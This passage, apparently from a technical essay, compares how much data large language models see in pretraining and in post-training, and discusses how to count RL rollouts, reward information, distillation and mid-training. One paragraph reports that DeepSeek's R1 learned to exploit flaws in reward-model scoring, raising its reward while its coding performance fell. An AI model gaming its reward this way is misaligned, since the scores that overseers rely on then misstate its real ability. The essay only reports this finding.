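The reported SFT total for the 32B model is 45.2 billion tokens, which fits within that limit. Two passes over 45.2 billion tokens would not fit unless SFT ran 39% faster than pretraining, and SFT used sequences four times as long, which usually slows training. The reported totals therefore probably count the tokens from both passes. The 7B model's SFT dataset would then hold about 22.7 billion unique tokens, and the ratio of pretraining tokens to unique SFT tokens would be about 270:1.

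Adding the other post-training datasets lowers the 134:1 ratio to no less than about 120:1, not counting rollouts. Think was trained on 150,000 preference comparisons, each with two responses. Each response and its prompt are limited to about 16,000 tokens together, so the comparisons hold at most 4.9 billion tokens. The 104,869 RL prompts hold at most 0.2 billion.

The 32B model's SFT ratio is about 126:1. Ettinger and colleagues made its final SFT version by averaging the weights of two runs with different learning rates. Each run processed the full 45.2 billion tokens, so counting both would roughly halve the ratio, although the second run added no new data.

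The Olmo 3 release also includes a 7B model called Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace. Its SFT stage used 3.4 billion tokens, for a ratio of about 1,800:1. Instruct used fewer SFT tokens than Think mainly because its examples are shorter. *Olmo Hybrid* lists an Instruct dataset with the same token total and 2,153,716 examples, only 5% fewer than Think's. If both token totals cover two passes over the data, the average example has about 790 tokens in the Instruct data and 10,000 in the Think data.

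### Other open models

SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, may have a similar ratio. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used it alongside Olmo 3 in their experiments. Provisional totals of 11.2 trillion pretraining tokens and 37.5 billion unique post-training tokens give a ratio of about 300:1, but these totals are less certain than those for Olmo 3. If the post-training total includes a mid-training stage on reasoning text, the ratio for SFT alone would be much higher. The comparison across generations below therefore leaves out SmolLM3.

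*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) gives 10 trillion training tokens for Snowball, a 2026 model from the open-development project Marin, but no total for post-training. Feuer promised a full technical report for November. The released model descends from a family of 14 post-trained models, some of them made by merging others, so even with complete figures the ratio would depend on whether the data from every branch is counted.

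### More examples and longer ones

SFT datasets can grow because they have more examples or longer ones. The balance between the two differs markedly among three of the models. The figures below count unique tokens, including prompts.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Llama 3.1 (2024) | Olmo 3 7B Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | 12,725 | 25 million | 2.27 million |
| Average tokens per example | 452 | 846 | about 10,000 |
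| SFT tokens | 5.75 million | 21 billion | 22.7 billion |

Between InstructGPT and Olmo 3, the number of SFT examples grew about 178-fold and their average length about 22-fold, so the total number of SFT tokens grew about 3,900-fold. The pretraining corpus grew only 20-fold.

Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 have almost the same number of SFT tokens, but Olmo 3 has about a tenth as many examples, each about twelve times as long. Olmo 3's ratio of pretraining to SFT tokens is lower almost entirely because Ai2 pretrained it on about 6 trillion tokens, while Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion.

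Most of the extra length in Olmo 3's examples comes from reasoning traces. Examples in the Instruct data average about 790 tokens, slightly fewer than Llama 3.1's. Other models, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated the reasoning and answers in the Think data. When Ettinger and colleagues regenerated incomplete responses, they allowed up to 32,000 tokens for each.

The number of examples overstates the number of distinct problems. About 62% of the Think examples come from sources that repeat a prompt with different responses. The largest of these sources has 752,997 mathematics examples but probably about 47,000 distinct problems, because it kept a 16-fold repetition from an earlier dataset.

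Developers also add examples to cover more skills. Ettinger and colleagues started with a test mixture of 100,000 reasoning examples and tested other sources one at a time, adding at most 100,000 examples from each. Adding verified examples from the SYNTHETIC-2 dataset raised the average benchmark score from 39.2 to 47.3. Adding examples of precise instruction-following raised the score on one test of that skill from 35.7 to 70.4. Nearly every source helped on at least one benchmark, so the final dataset included some of each.

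NVIDIA's growth is clearest in agent data, which records a model working through a task with tools. The two Nemotron reports give these figures:

| Type of data | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with tool use | 15,588 (Nemotron 3 Nano) | 279,116 (Nemotron 3 Super) |
| Tasks in a computer terminal | 84,864 (Nemotron 3 Super) | about 370,000 (Nemotron 3 Ultra) |

Some of these examples have also become longer. The search examples for Super averaged 12 tool calls. For Ultra, NVIDIA kept those examples and added harder questions that take 50 to 100 searches. It also included documents and questions of up to 512,000 tokens. InstructGPT's entire SFT dataset, prompts included, would fit into 12 of Ultra's longest examples, ignoring differences between tokenizers.

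Software-engineering records may be among the longest. An unconfirmed estimate for NVIDIA's public dataset Nemotron-SFT-SWE-v3.5 is about 60,000 tokens per record. Records that long are at least possible in practice, because *TRAJLONG* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture containing this dataset, using sequences of 128,000 tokens.

An example of 60,000 tokens is about 130 times as long as a complete InstructGPT example, which averaged 452 tokens. Comparing it with the 38 tokens of a typical InstructGPT demonstration would suggest a 1,600-fold increase, but those 38 tokens are only the answer, and only for prompts that contractors wrote, whereas the 60,000 include the task and the output of every tool.

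A training example's influence isn't always proportional to its length. In the first stage of Super's SFT, NVIDIA averaged the loss over all output tokens, so a response of 20,000 tokens had 100 times the weight of a response of 200. Using this method alone made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short answer. NVIDIA therefore added a second stage in which it averaged the loss within each conversation and then across conversations. In that stage the two responses had equal weight, although the longer one still added 100 times as much to the token count.

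### The ratio across generations

The next table counts SFT tokens trained on, including prompts and repeated passes, because Ultra's settings don't show how many of its tokens are unique. Some older models therefore have lower ratios here than in the previous section's table. The table excludes preference data and rollouts.

| Model | Date | Pretraining tokens | SFT examples | SFT tokens trained on | Counting rule | Token ratio |
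|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 300 billion | 12,725 | 11.5 million | 2 epochs, published lengths | 26,000:1 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 2 trillion | 27,540 | 15 million | 2 epochs, length (a) | 137,000:1 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 9 trillion | 1 million | 1.2 billion | 1 epoch for code, 3 for the rest, length (b) | 7,600:1 |
| Qwen2 | 2024 | 7 trillion | 500,000 | 0.85 billion | 2 epochs, length (b) | 8,300:1 |
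| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 25 million | 21 billion | 1 epoch assumed, published length | 740:1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 18 trillion | 1 million | 1.7 billion | 2 epochs, length (b) | 11,000:1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | November 2025 | 6.08 trillion | 2.15 million (c) | 3.4 billion | Published total, assumed to cover 2 epochs | 1,800:1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | November 2025 | 6.08 trillion | 2.27 million | 45.4 billion | Published total, assumed to cover 2 epochs | 134:1 |
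| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 20 trillion | about 9 million listed (d) | 70.3 billion | Rows multiplied by row length | 285:1 |

The notes mark these assumptions: (a) SFT examples are as long as a single prompt and response in Meta's preference data; (b) examples average 846.1 tokens, as in Llama 3.1; (c) the dataset has as many examples as the one in *Olmo Hybrid* with the same token total; (d) the total includes only the types of data for which NVIDIA gives a number, and NVIDIA may not have used every example.

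Between InstructGPT in 2022 and Nemotron 3 Ultra in 2026, pretraining tokens increased about 67-fold and SFT tokens about 6,100-fold, so the ratio of pretraining to SFT tokens fell by a factor of about 92. Most of the growth in pretraining came by 2024, when Qwen2.5 reached 18 trillion tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra used only 11% more.

Some of the apparent trend could reflect differences between developers, however. OpenAI and Meta made the earliest models in the table, while Ai2 and NVIDIA made the latest, and the table doesn't show how the ratio changed at OpenAI after 2022 or at Meta after 2024. Ettinger and colleagues note that Olmo 3 32B trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size. If Qwen 3 had used Olmo 3's SFT data, its ratio would have been roughly 750:1, compared with 126:1 for Olmo 3.

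Two NVIDIA models provide a better test because the same company made both. The ratio fell from about 7,600:1 for Nemotron-4 340B to 285:1 for Ultra two years later, a factor of about 27. The earlier figure assumes the same example length as Llama 3.1. But even if every Nemotron-4 example had filled a 4,096-token sequence, the ratio would have started at about 1,570:1 and still fallen more than fivefold. Pretraining data roughly doubled over the same period, so most of the change came from growth in SFT data.

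Preference data did not grow in the same way. Meta reported more than 10 million human-annotated examples for the first Llama 3 models, whereas Olmo 3 used between 150,000 and 260,000 comparisons, depending on the model. Ettinger and colleagues built the comparisons for Think without human judges. They took the preferred response from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model's answer would usually be better.

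They kept the preference dataset small partly because more training eventually made results worse. They also found that after Think's SFT stage, training it further to imitate reasoning traces from the larger Qwen 3 model lowered its performance. The same traces became useful again when paired with worse responses in preference training. The ratio may therefore stop falling at some point, at least for developers who rely on imitating the same few open models.

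Token ratios also understate how much of the work now happens after pretraining. For Olmo 3 32B, pretraining and mid-training took about 47 days and post-training about 9, or roughly 5:1 in elapsed time compared with 126:1 in tokens. Ettinger and colleagues ran the post-training stages several times with different settings, and testing the results took up much of the time. Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, adds that the institute later extended the 32B model's RL run by 21 days on 224 GPUs. The extra training improved scores on one instruction-following benchmark by more than 20 points. It reused the same prompts, so it would not change any of the ratios above.

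## How should data generated during reinforcement learning be counted?

Data from an RL run should be counted in prompts, rollouts and tokens generated by the model, because no single count is enough. The run that trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had roughly 208,000 prompts, 5.3 million rollouts and 35 billion generated tokens. But the rewards in that run contain at most about a megabyte of information in total.

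### How a small prompt set becomes a lot of text

An RL run repeats one cycle, often thousands of times:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from the dataset.
2. The model generates a group of rollouts for each prompt. It picks tokens partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
3. A reward model or an automatic check scores each rollout.
4. The program updates the model to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
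5. The updated model generates new rollouts for the next batch.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), judges each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the formula as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. The result, $A_i$, is the rollout's advantage, which sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages it. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

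If all 16 rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal about the task, but its tokens still add to the total. When NVIDIA trained a competitive-programming specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra, it reduced this waste by removing every problem that the starting model solved in all eight attempts. Only 3,500 problems remained, but training on them raised the score on one coding benchmark by 2.4 points.

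Rollouts go out of date as the model changes, so they don't form a dataset that a developer would publish. DeepSeek trained on each rollout once.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, without any SFT. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps:

$$10{,}400 \times 32 \times 16 = 5{,}324{,}800 \text{ rollouts}$$

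This total depends on what counts as a step. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512. The paper defines a step as one update to the model, and each update used one batch, so the run produced 5.3 million rollouts. If each step had used all 8,192, the total would have been 85 million.

The number of different questions is less certain. The run used 332,800 questions, counting repeats. The paper describes this as 1.6 epochs, which implies 208,000 different questions. But the paper's list of RL data has only about 80,000 reasoning questions, which would mean about 4.2 epochs. That list may instead describe the data for R1, which DeepSeek developed after R1-Zero.

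The published settings give only an upper limit on the number of tokens generated. DeepSeek capped rollouts at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. If every rollout had reached the cap, the model would have generated 211 billion tokens.

A more realistic estimate uses the average length of the reasoning examples in R1's SFT data, about 6,500 tokens. At that length, R1-Zero's rollouts would total about 35 billion tokens. This average is only a rough guide, because DeepSeek chose those examples for correctness and readability, and R1-Zero's rollouts grew much longer during training.

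| What to count | R1-Zero | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 208,000 | The run lasted 1.6 epochs |
| Rollouts | 5.3 million | None |
| Generated tokens, estimate | about 35 billion | Rollouts average 6,500 tokens |
| Generated tokens, upper limit | 211 billion | Every rollout reached the cap |

DeepSeek's model wrote about 800 tokens for each token of prompt. This estimate uses the average lengths DeepSeek gives for its mathematics, science and logic questions, which work out to about 207 tokens overall. At that length, 208,000 prompts contain 43 million tokens.

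Similar text is counted differently when a developer saves it as a dataset. To build R1's SFT dataset, DeepSeek took a model that had been through an RL stage, sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept about 600,000 correct ones. Adding about 200,000 other examples brought the dataset to 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek also used it to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models. Those 4.3 billion tokens would appear in any count of post-training data, while R1-Zero's 35 billion would usually be left out.

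### Nemotron 3 Ultra

For Ultra's main RL stage, NVIDIA used a "global batch size of 8192", with 16 rollouts per sample. It limited rollouts to 48,000 tokens at first, then 64,000. These settings cap the number of tokens in one step but not in the whole run. At this scale, rollouts could quickly exceed Ultra's 70.3 billion SFT tokens.

The 8,192 could be a number of rollouts or a number of prompts, and the difference is 16-fold.

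| What the 8,192 counts | Limit per rollout | Most tokens per step | Full-length steps to match SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (from 512 prompts) | 48,000 | 393 million | 179 |
| Rollouts (from 512 prompts) | 64,000 | 524 million | 135 |
| Prompts (with 131,072 rollouts) | 48,000 | 6.3 billion | 12 |
| Prompts (with 131,072 rollouts) | 64,000 | 8.4 billion | 9 |

It most likely counts rollouts. NVIDIA trained one of its specialist models with mostly the same setup but 128 prompts per batch, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives that batch size as 2,048, which is 128 × 16.

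Most rollouts would stop short of the limit. If they averaged 12,000 tokens, a quarter of the lower limit, RL would need about 715 steps to match SFT's token count. Counting the rollouts would then halve Ultra's ratio of pretraining to post-training tokens, from 285:1 to about 142:1.

The number of steps is a poor substitute for any of these counts. If Ultra's 8,192 per step are rollouts, each of its steps uses as many rollouts as 16 R1-Zero steps, and Ultra would match R1-Zero's total of 5.3 million rollouts in about 650 steps.

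Agent tasks complicate the token count further because part of the text is tool output. NVIDIA's software-engineering specialist model took up to 200 turns per task, running commands and reading the results. NVIDIA also excluded unfinished attempts from the loss. A model can therefore generate, process and train on different numbers of tokens.

### How much information do the rewards contain?

A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit per rollout. On that basis, *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, estimates the information in R1-Zero's training at 5.3 million bits.

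A policy-gradient update multiplies a gradient by the rollout's advantage, $A$. The gradient depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so only $A$ depends on the reward. The update therefore can't contain more information about the reward than $A$ does. If $A$ can take $B$ different values, that is at most $\log_2 B$ bits per rollout.

Measuring in bits can reverse a comparison made in tokens. R1-Zero's rollouts contain about eight times as many tokens as R1's SFT dataset. But Thinking Machines estimates that memorising typical text takes about one bit per token. At that rate, the SFT dataset contains about 4.3 billion bits, roughly 800 times the 5.3 million bits in R1-Zero's rewards.

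If RL supplies so little information, training should need to adjust only a few parameters to absorb it. Thinking Machines also tested this prediction, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small matrices added to it. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the smallest version trained only about 3 million and still matched full fine-tuning in RL on mathematics problems. In SFT, small versions fell behind full fine-tuning once the dataset was too large for them.

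These results fit the argument, but they don't show that a model learns a full bit from each rollout.

A low bit count also doesn't imply a small change in what the model can do. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Beren observes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. Beren also notes that SFT on a model's own successful rollouts works less well than RL, although SFT provides a signal at every token and should easily outperform RL if the number of bits decided the outcome.

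### Can RL supply more than one bit per rollout?

Developers can use graded rewards, which distinguish more outcomes than success and failure. DeepSeek did this to a small degree with R1-Zero by adding a reward for following the required format. If the accuracy and format rewards were each 0 or 1, their total had three possible values and could convey up to 1.58 bits per response. That raises the limit for the whole run from 5.3 million bits to 8.4 million.

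Graded rewards can carry more information than pass-or-fail ones, but still far less per token than pretraining data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory convey 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Even all 32 bits, spread over a 6,500-token rollout, would come to only about 0.005 bits per token, about 600 times less than the initiative's estimate of 3 bits for a pretraining token.

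A more detailed reward can also be wrong in more ways. DeepSeek trained R1 on scores from reward models for general tasks such as writing, and found that with too much of this training, R1 learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. The reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage.

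Another reply is that the one-bit limit covers only the reward, while prompts and tests also contain information. The mathematics, science and logic prompts in DeepSeek's list total about 13 million tokens, which even at one bit per token is more information than all of R1-Zero's rewards. These prompts determine what the model practises, although RL doesn't train it to predict them. Similarly, when a program passes a comprehensive set of hidden tests, its one-bit reward sums up many separate checks.

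In agent tasks, the environment also supplies text such as search results and error messages, but an ordinary policy-gradient update doesn't train the model to predict it either. Thinking Machines notes that an agent might learn much more from each rollout through model-based RL, in which it learns to predict what it will observe. The one-bit limit may therefore apply only to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO.

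### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation gives every token in a rollout its own advantage, which compares how likely the teacher and the student were to choose that token. At token $t$ it is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher would have given it 5%, the advantage is about −2.3 and the update makes the token less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. Some tokens therefore provide much more training signal than others. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the tokens that began a mistaken line of reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost none, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

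To compare the two kinds of signal directly, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. RL took 70 steps to reach its final performance. The student matched that performance in fewer than 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less computation.

Another of its experiments shows that the prompt count can be a poor measure of how much data was used. The company distilled from a single mathematics problem for 20 steps, with 256 rollouts per step, or 5,120 in total. The student came close to the teacher's performance.

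However, the student in these experiments learned behaviour already discovered through RL. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that when problems with checkable answers are scarce, developers use rewards to train models that can discover better behaviour, and a teacher's token-level scores to transfer that behaviour to a smaller model.

In Ultra's distillation stage, each batch had 1,024 prompts with one rollout each, of up to 192,000 tokens. A batch of full-length rollouts would contain 197 million tokens, each with its own score, compared with 8,192 rewards in an RL batch (if the batch size of 8,192 counts rollouts). Actual distillation batches probably contained far fewer tokens, because NVIDIA used single-turn rollouts for most agent tasks.

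A score for every token doesn't guarantee that the student learns more:

- **More detailed scores did not help.** NVIDIA tried having the student match the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, instead of only the one it had generated. Results did not improve, and on some agent benchmarks they were worse.
- **Better teachers can teach less.** Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, trained the same student with different teachers. Larger teachers with higher benchmark scores passed on little, while RL-trained teachers of the student's own size produced substantial gains.
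- **The scores can be noisy.** Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, proved that on-policy distillation gives a less noisy signal than SFT when student and teacher are already similar. When they are far apart, it can be much noisier.

NVIDIA found a similar limit. Distillation closed 88% of the gap between student and teacher on a software-engineering benchmark but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. NVIDIA attributes the smaller gain to extra data that the reasoning teacher had trained on and the student had not. The student rarely produced the kind of reasoning that the teacher had learned, so the teacher could rarely reward it.

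When a model is distilled from separately trained teachers, counting only the final student's data leaves out much of the post-training. NVIDIA trained the reasoning teacher on a separate 40 billion SFT tokens. Adding them to Ultra's 70.3 billion would lower its ratio of pretraining to SFT tokens from 285:1 to about 181:1, although Ultra learned from most of the teacher's data only indirectly, if at all. DeepSeek used a similar method for its V4 models, training separate specialists with SFT and RL and then combining them by on-policy distillation (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

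### Which count to use

| Question | Most suitable count |
|---|---|
| How much did the developer have to collect, and how varied was it? | Different prompts and environments |
| How much feedback did the model receive from rewards? | Rollouts, with the success rate and the number of possible reward values |
| How much computation did the run need? | All tokens processed, including prompts and tool output |
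| How much text did the model learn from token by token? | SFT response tokens, plus rollout tokens scored by a teacher |

For the token ratio, the most practical rule is to leave rollouts out of the main figure and give a second ratio that includes them. The main figure compares datasets that developers collected or saved, which is also what they most often publish. The second ratio should list RL rollouts and distillation rollouts separately, because a 10,000-token rollout may get a single score in RL but 10,000 scores, one per token, in distillation. Data used only to train a teacher should also have its own entry, since adding it to the student's total would count text that the student never trained on.

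## Where does pretraining end and post-training begin?

Developers decide where pretraining ends and post-training begins, and moving that line can change the ratio of pretraining to post-training tokens by a factor of more than 100. The disputed stages are the late ones that train the model on selected text, which developers call mid-training, a second phase, annealing or long-context extension.

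The table gives the ratio for four models, counting these late stages first as pretraining and then as post-training. One of the four, A.X K2, is a 688-billion-parameter model that the Korean company SK Telecom describes in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | General pretraining (tokens) | Late stages (tokens) | Post-training (tokens) | Ratio, late stages as pretraining | Ratio, late stages as post-training |
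|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion | 300:1 | 2.5:1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 15 trillion | 5.03 trillion | 70.3 billion | 285:1 | 2.9:1 |
| A.X K2 | 6.4 trillion | 1.76 trillion | 60.6 billion | 135:1 | 3.5:1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 5.93 trillion | 0.15 trillion | 45.4 billion | 134:1 | 30:1 |

All the SmolLM3 figures are provisional. For the other three models, the post-training column covers only SFT. The totals for Ultra and Olmo 3 include prompts and repeated passes. A.X K2's total counts each example once, and the calculation assumes that it includes prompts.

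The four ratios differ by little more than a factor of two when the late stages are counted as pretraining. Counting those stages as post-training instead changes each ratio by a factor of between 4 and 120. A.X K2 and Olmo 3 have almost the same ratio under the first rule, but Olmo 3's is nearly nine times as high under the second.

The very high ratios of 2024 also depend on which training stages count as pretraining. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes the last trillion of the model's 9 trillion tokens as "continued pretraining". Counting that trillion as post-training would lower the ratio from 7,600:1 to 8:1.

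The point at which the late stage starts also varies between models. NVIDIA switched to a higher-quality mixture after 94% of pretraining in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), after 80% in *Nemotron 3 Super* and after about 75% in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*.

The training itself may change little at the boundary between pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, SK Telecom cut A.X K2's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. The main SFT stage then used a peak rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and sequences as long as those at the end of pretraining.

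### Instruction data in pretraining

Dividing the data by stage still hides the instructions and answers that developers mix into pretraining. SK Telecom reports the share of "Instruction" data, which it defines as data in SFT format, in each stage of A.X K2's pretraining. Multiplying each share by the stage's total tokens gives the number of instruction tokens.

| Stage | Tokens | Instruction share | Instruction tokens |
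|---|---|---|---|
| 1: general knowledge | 6.4 trillion | 3.45% | 220.8 billion |
| 2: high-quality reasoning | 1.4 trillion | 22.49% | 314.9 billion |
| 3A: extension to 32,000-token texts | 0.22 trillion | 10.83% | 23.8 billion |
| 3B and 3C: extension to 128,000-token texts | 0.14 trillion | 9.14% | 12.8 billion |
| Total | 8.16 trillion | 7.0% | 572.3 billion |

A.X K2 was therefore trained on more than nine times as much instruction data in pretraining as in SFT. Reclassifying only this instruction data as post-training data lowers the ratio of pretraining to post-training data from 135:1 to about 12:1. This estimate assumes that the model was trained on the planned mixture. That is least certain for Stage 1, because SK Telecom stopped it at 6.4 trillion of a planned 8 trillion tokens.

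Agent data follows the same pattern. It makes up 15% of Stage 3A and 26% of Stages 3B and 3C. That is about 69 billion tokens, four times the 17 billion in SFT.

NVIDIA has included instruction data in pretraining since at least April 2025, when *Nemotron-H* (2025) listed "synthetic SFT-style data" as one of seven categories of pretraining data. Ultra's pretraining data has three such categories, covering code, science and mathematics, and general tasks. One percent of Ultra's pretraining is 200 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as in its SFT run. If the three categories together made up 5% of pretraining, counting them as SFT data would lower Ultra's ratio of pretraining to SFT tokens from 285:1 to about 18:1. NVIDIA also included more SFT-style data, some of it long examples, in a further 33 billion tokens of training on long texts.

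Other developers now reuse NVIDIA's data in the same way. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists 586 billion training tokens, counting repeats, from Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, a dataset whose name contains both labels. The model's pretraining also includes two passes over Nemotron-SFT-Agentic-v2, a much smaller set of agent data.

### Does early instruction data help?

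NVIDIA cites one study in particular as its reason for including SFT-style data. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens. One saw only general data. For the other three, 20% of the tokens came from questions with reasoned answers:

- a large, diverse dataset of 336 billion tokens and uneven quality (Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1 again)
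- a small, high-quality dataset of 1.2 million examples with long reasoning traces
- both datasets combined

They then fine-tuned all four on the small, high-quality dataset.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average score after pretraining | Average score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| Small, high-quality | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Large, diverse | 64.09 | 46.70 |
| Both | 64.07 | 50.95 |

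The scores after SFT are lower because they come from a harder set of benchmarks. The gap between the first and last models remained after RL, when they scored 37.92 and 56.66 respectively.

Akter and colleagues also tested whether doubling the SFT data would let the model without early reasoning data catch up. Its score rose to 34.01, still below the scores of the other three models. They report a gain of 7.39 points over a baseline of 26.62, but that baseline appears to be an average over several SFT datasets. Compared with the 29.92 in the table, the gain is about 4 points.

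The models in the catch-up test differed in how much reasoning data they saw as well as when they saw it. The other models had seen 200 billion tokens of it in pretraining. Each SFT run used 4.8 million examples, so doubling the SFT data added at most about 157 billion tokens, assuming every example filled the 32,000-token window, and probably far fewer. The test therefore shows that doubling SFT was not enough to catch up, but not whether an equal amount of late data would have been.

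Another result is better evidence that timing matters. The large, diverse dataset raised scores by about 11 points when used in pretraining. But models with early reasoning data averaged only 31.54 after SFT on it, compared with 44.99 after SFT on the small dataset. The same examples can thus be useful in pretraining but a poor choice for post-training, even though the count has no fixed point where one ends and the other begins.

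Early instruction data may also raise scores by making a model familiar with the test format. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Index SLM Technical Report*, using a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. They continued pretraining from one checkpoint in two runs with the same settings, except that instructions made up 7% of the data in one run.

| Benchmark | Without instructions | With 7% instructions |
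|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

At 4 million tokens per step, each run's 50,000 steps would total 200 billion tokens, and 7% of that is 14 billion. Li and colleagues treat the effect as a warning about benchmark comparisons because it is large enough to reorder public rankings. Bilibili released full models of both kinds so that others could judge the effect themselves.

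The two studies support different readings. SFT did not remove most of the gap between Akter and colleagues' models, as it should have if instruction data taught only the test format, since all the models practised answering questions during SFT. Li and colleagues' results don't settle the matter, because Bilibili built its chat model only from the version with instruction data, leaving no fine-tuned version of the other for comparison.

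NVIDIA's more recent tests can also be read both ways. For Ultra, the company generated new questions modelled on the training sections of public benchmarks. Adding them to 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining raised an earlier model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose only from 64.8 to 66.6.

### Pretraining text in post-training

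Post-training can also include pretraining data. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT with RL, they mixed in updates on GPT-3's pretraining data, because RL alone made the model worse at some standard language tasks. They used eight pretraining examples for every rollout, or about 2 million for 256,000 rollouts. If each example filled GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, this text would total 4.2 billion tokens, around 100 times the size of the three post-training datasets combined. If it counted as post-training data, InstructGPT's ratio of pretraining to post-training data would be about 70:1 instead of thousands to one.

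Bilibili similarly mixed pretraining text into its SFT data. In its best configuration, 40% of the tokens were replayed pretraining text and about 60% were instruction data. Counting the replayed text makes the SFT dataset two-thirds larger and lowers the ratio of pretraining to SFT data by 40%.

Replay raised the model's overall score on an internal test from 1.818 to 1.929 out of 3. Scores rose for open-ended questions, from 1.498 to 2.353, and for writing and riddles, but fell for following instructions, knowledge and mathematics.

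The model has already trained on replayed text, so replaying it raises the number of tokens trained on but adds few or no unique tokens. Replayed text should have its own entry, because counting it in the post-training total makes the developer's set of new examples look larger than it is.

### Models built on other models

The boundary is even harder to place when one company starts from another's finished model. Composer 2, a coding model from the company behind the code editor Cursor, is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already pretrained. All of Cursor's own training therefore adapted an existing model, whatever form the data took.

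An invented case shows the possible counts. Suppose a company takes a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, trains it to predict the next token on 500 billion tokens of code, then post-trains it on 20 billion:

- If all next-token prediction on general text and code counts as pretraining, the ratio is 775:1.
- If everything the second company did counts as post-training, it is about 29:1.
- If only the second company's data counts, it is 25:1.
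- If the starting model had already been through 60 billion tokens of post-training, adding them lowers the first ratio to about 194:1.

The smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's SFT data are a simpler example. For a Llama 3.1 model, Meta used 15 trillion pretraining tokens and DeepSeek used 4.3 billion SFT tokens, a ratio of about 3,500:1 if each SFT example is counted once. This ratio combines two companies' data and leaves out any post-training by Meta.

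### Three figures instead of two

Developers could remove most of this ambiguity by publishing separate totals for general pretraining, mid-training and post-training. For A.X K2, these would be 6.4 trillion, 1.76 trillion and 60.6 billion tokens. Readers could then calculate the ratio under either rule and compare models using the same rule.

It is better to divide training data by stage than by type, because a training log records when the mixture changed, while deciding what counts as instruction data takes judgment. For example, SK Telecom lists question-and-answer data separately from its "Instruction" category. Counting those 78 billion tokens as post-training data too would lower A.X K2's ratio from 12:1 to about 11:1. Developers should still give the share of instruction data in each of the first two totals, since a stage labelled as general pretraining can contain a lot of it. The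 instruction data in A.X K2's first stage alone was more than three times the size of the SFT dataset.

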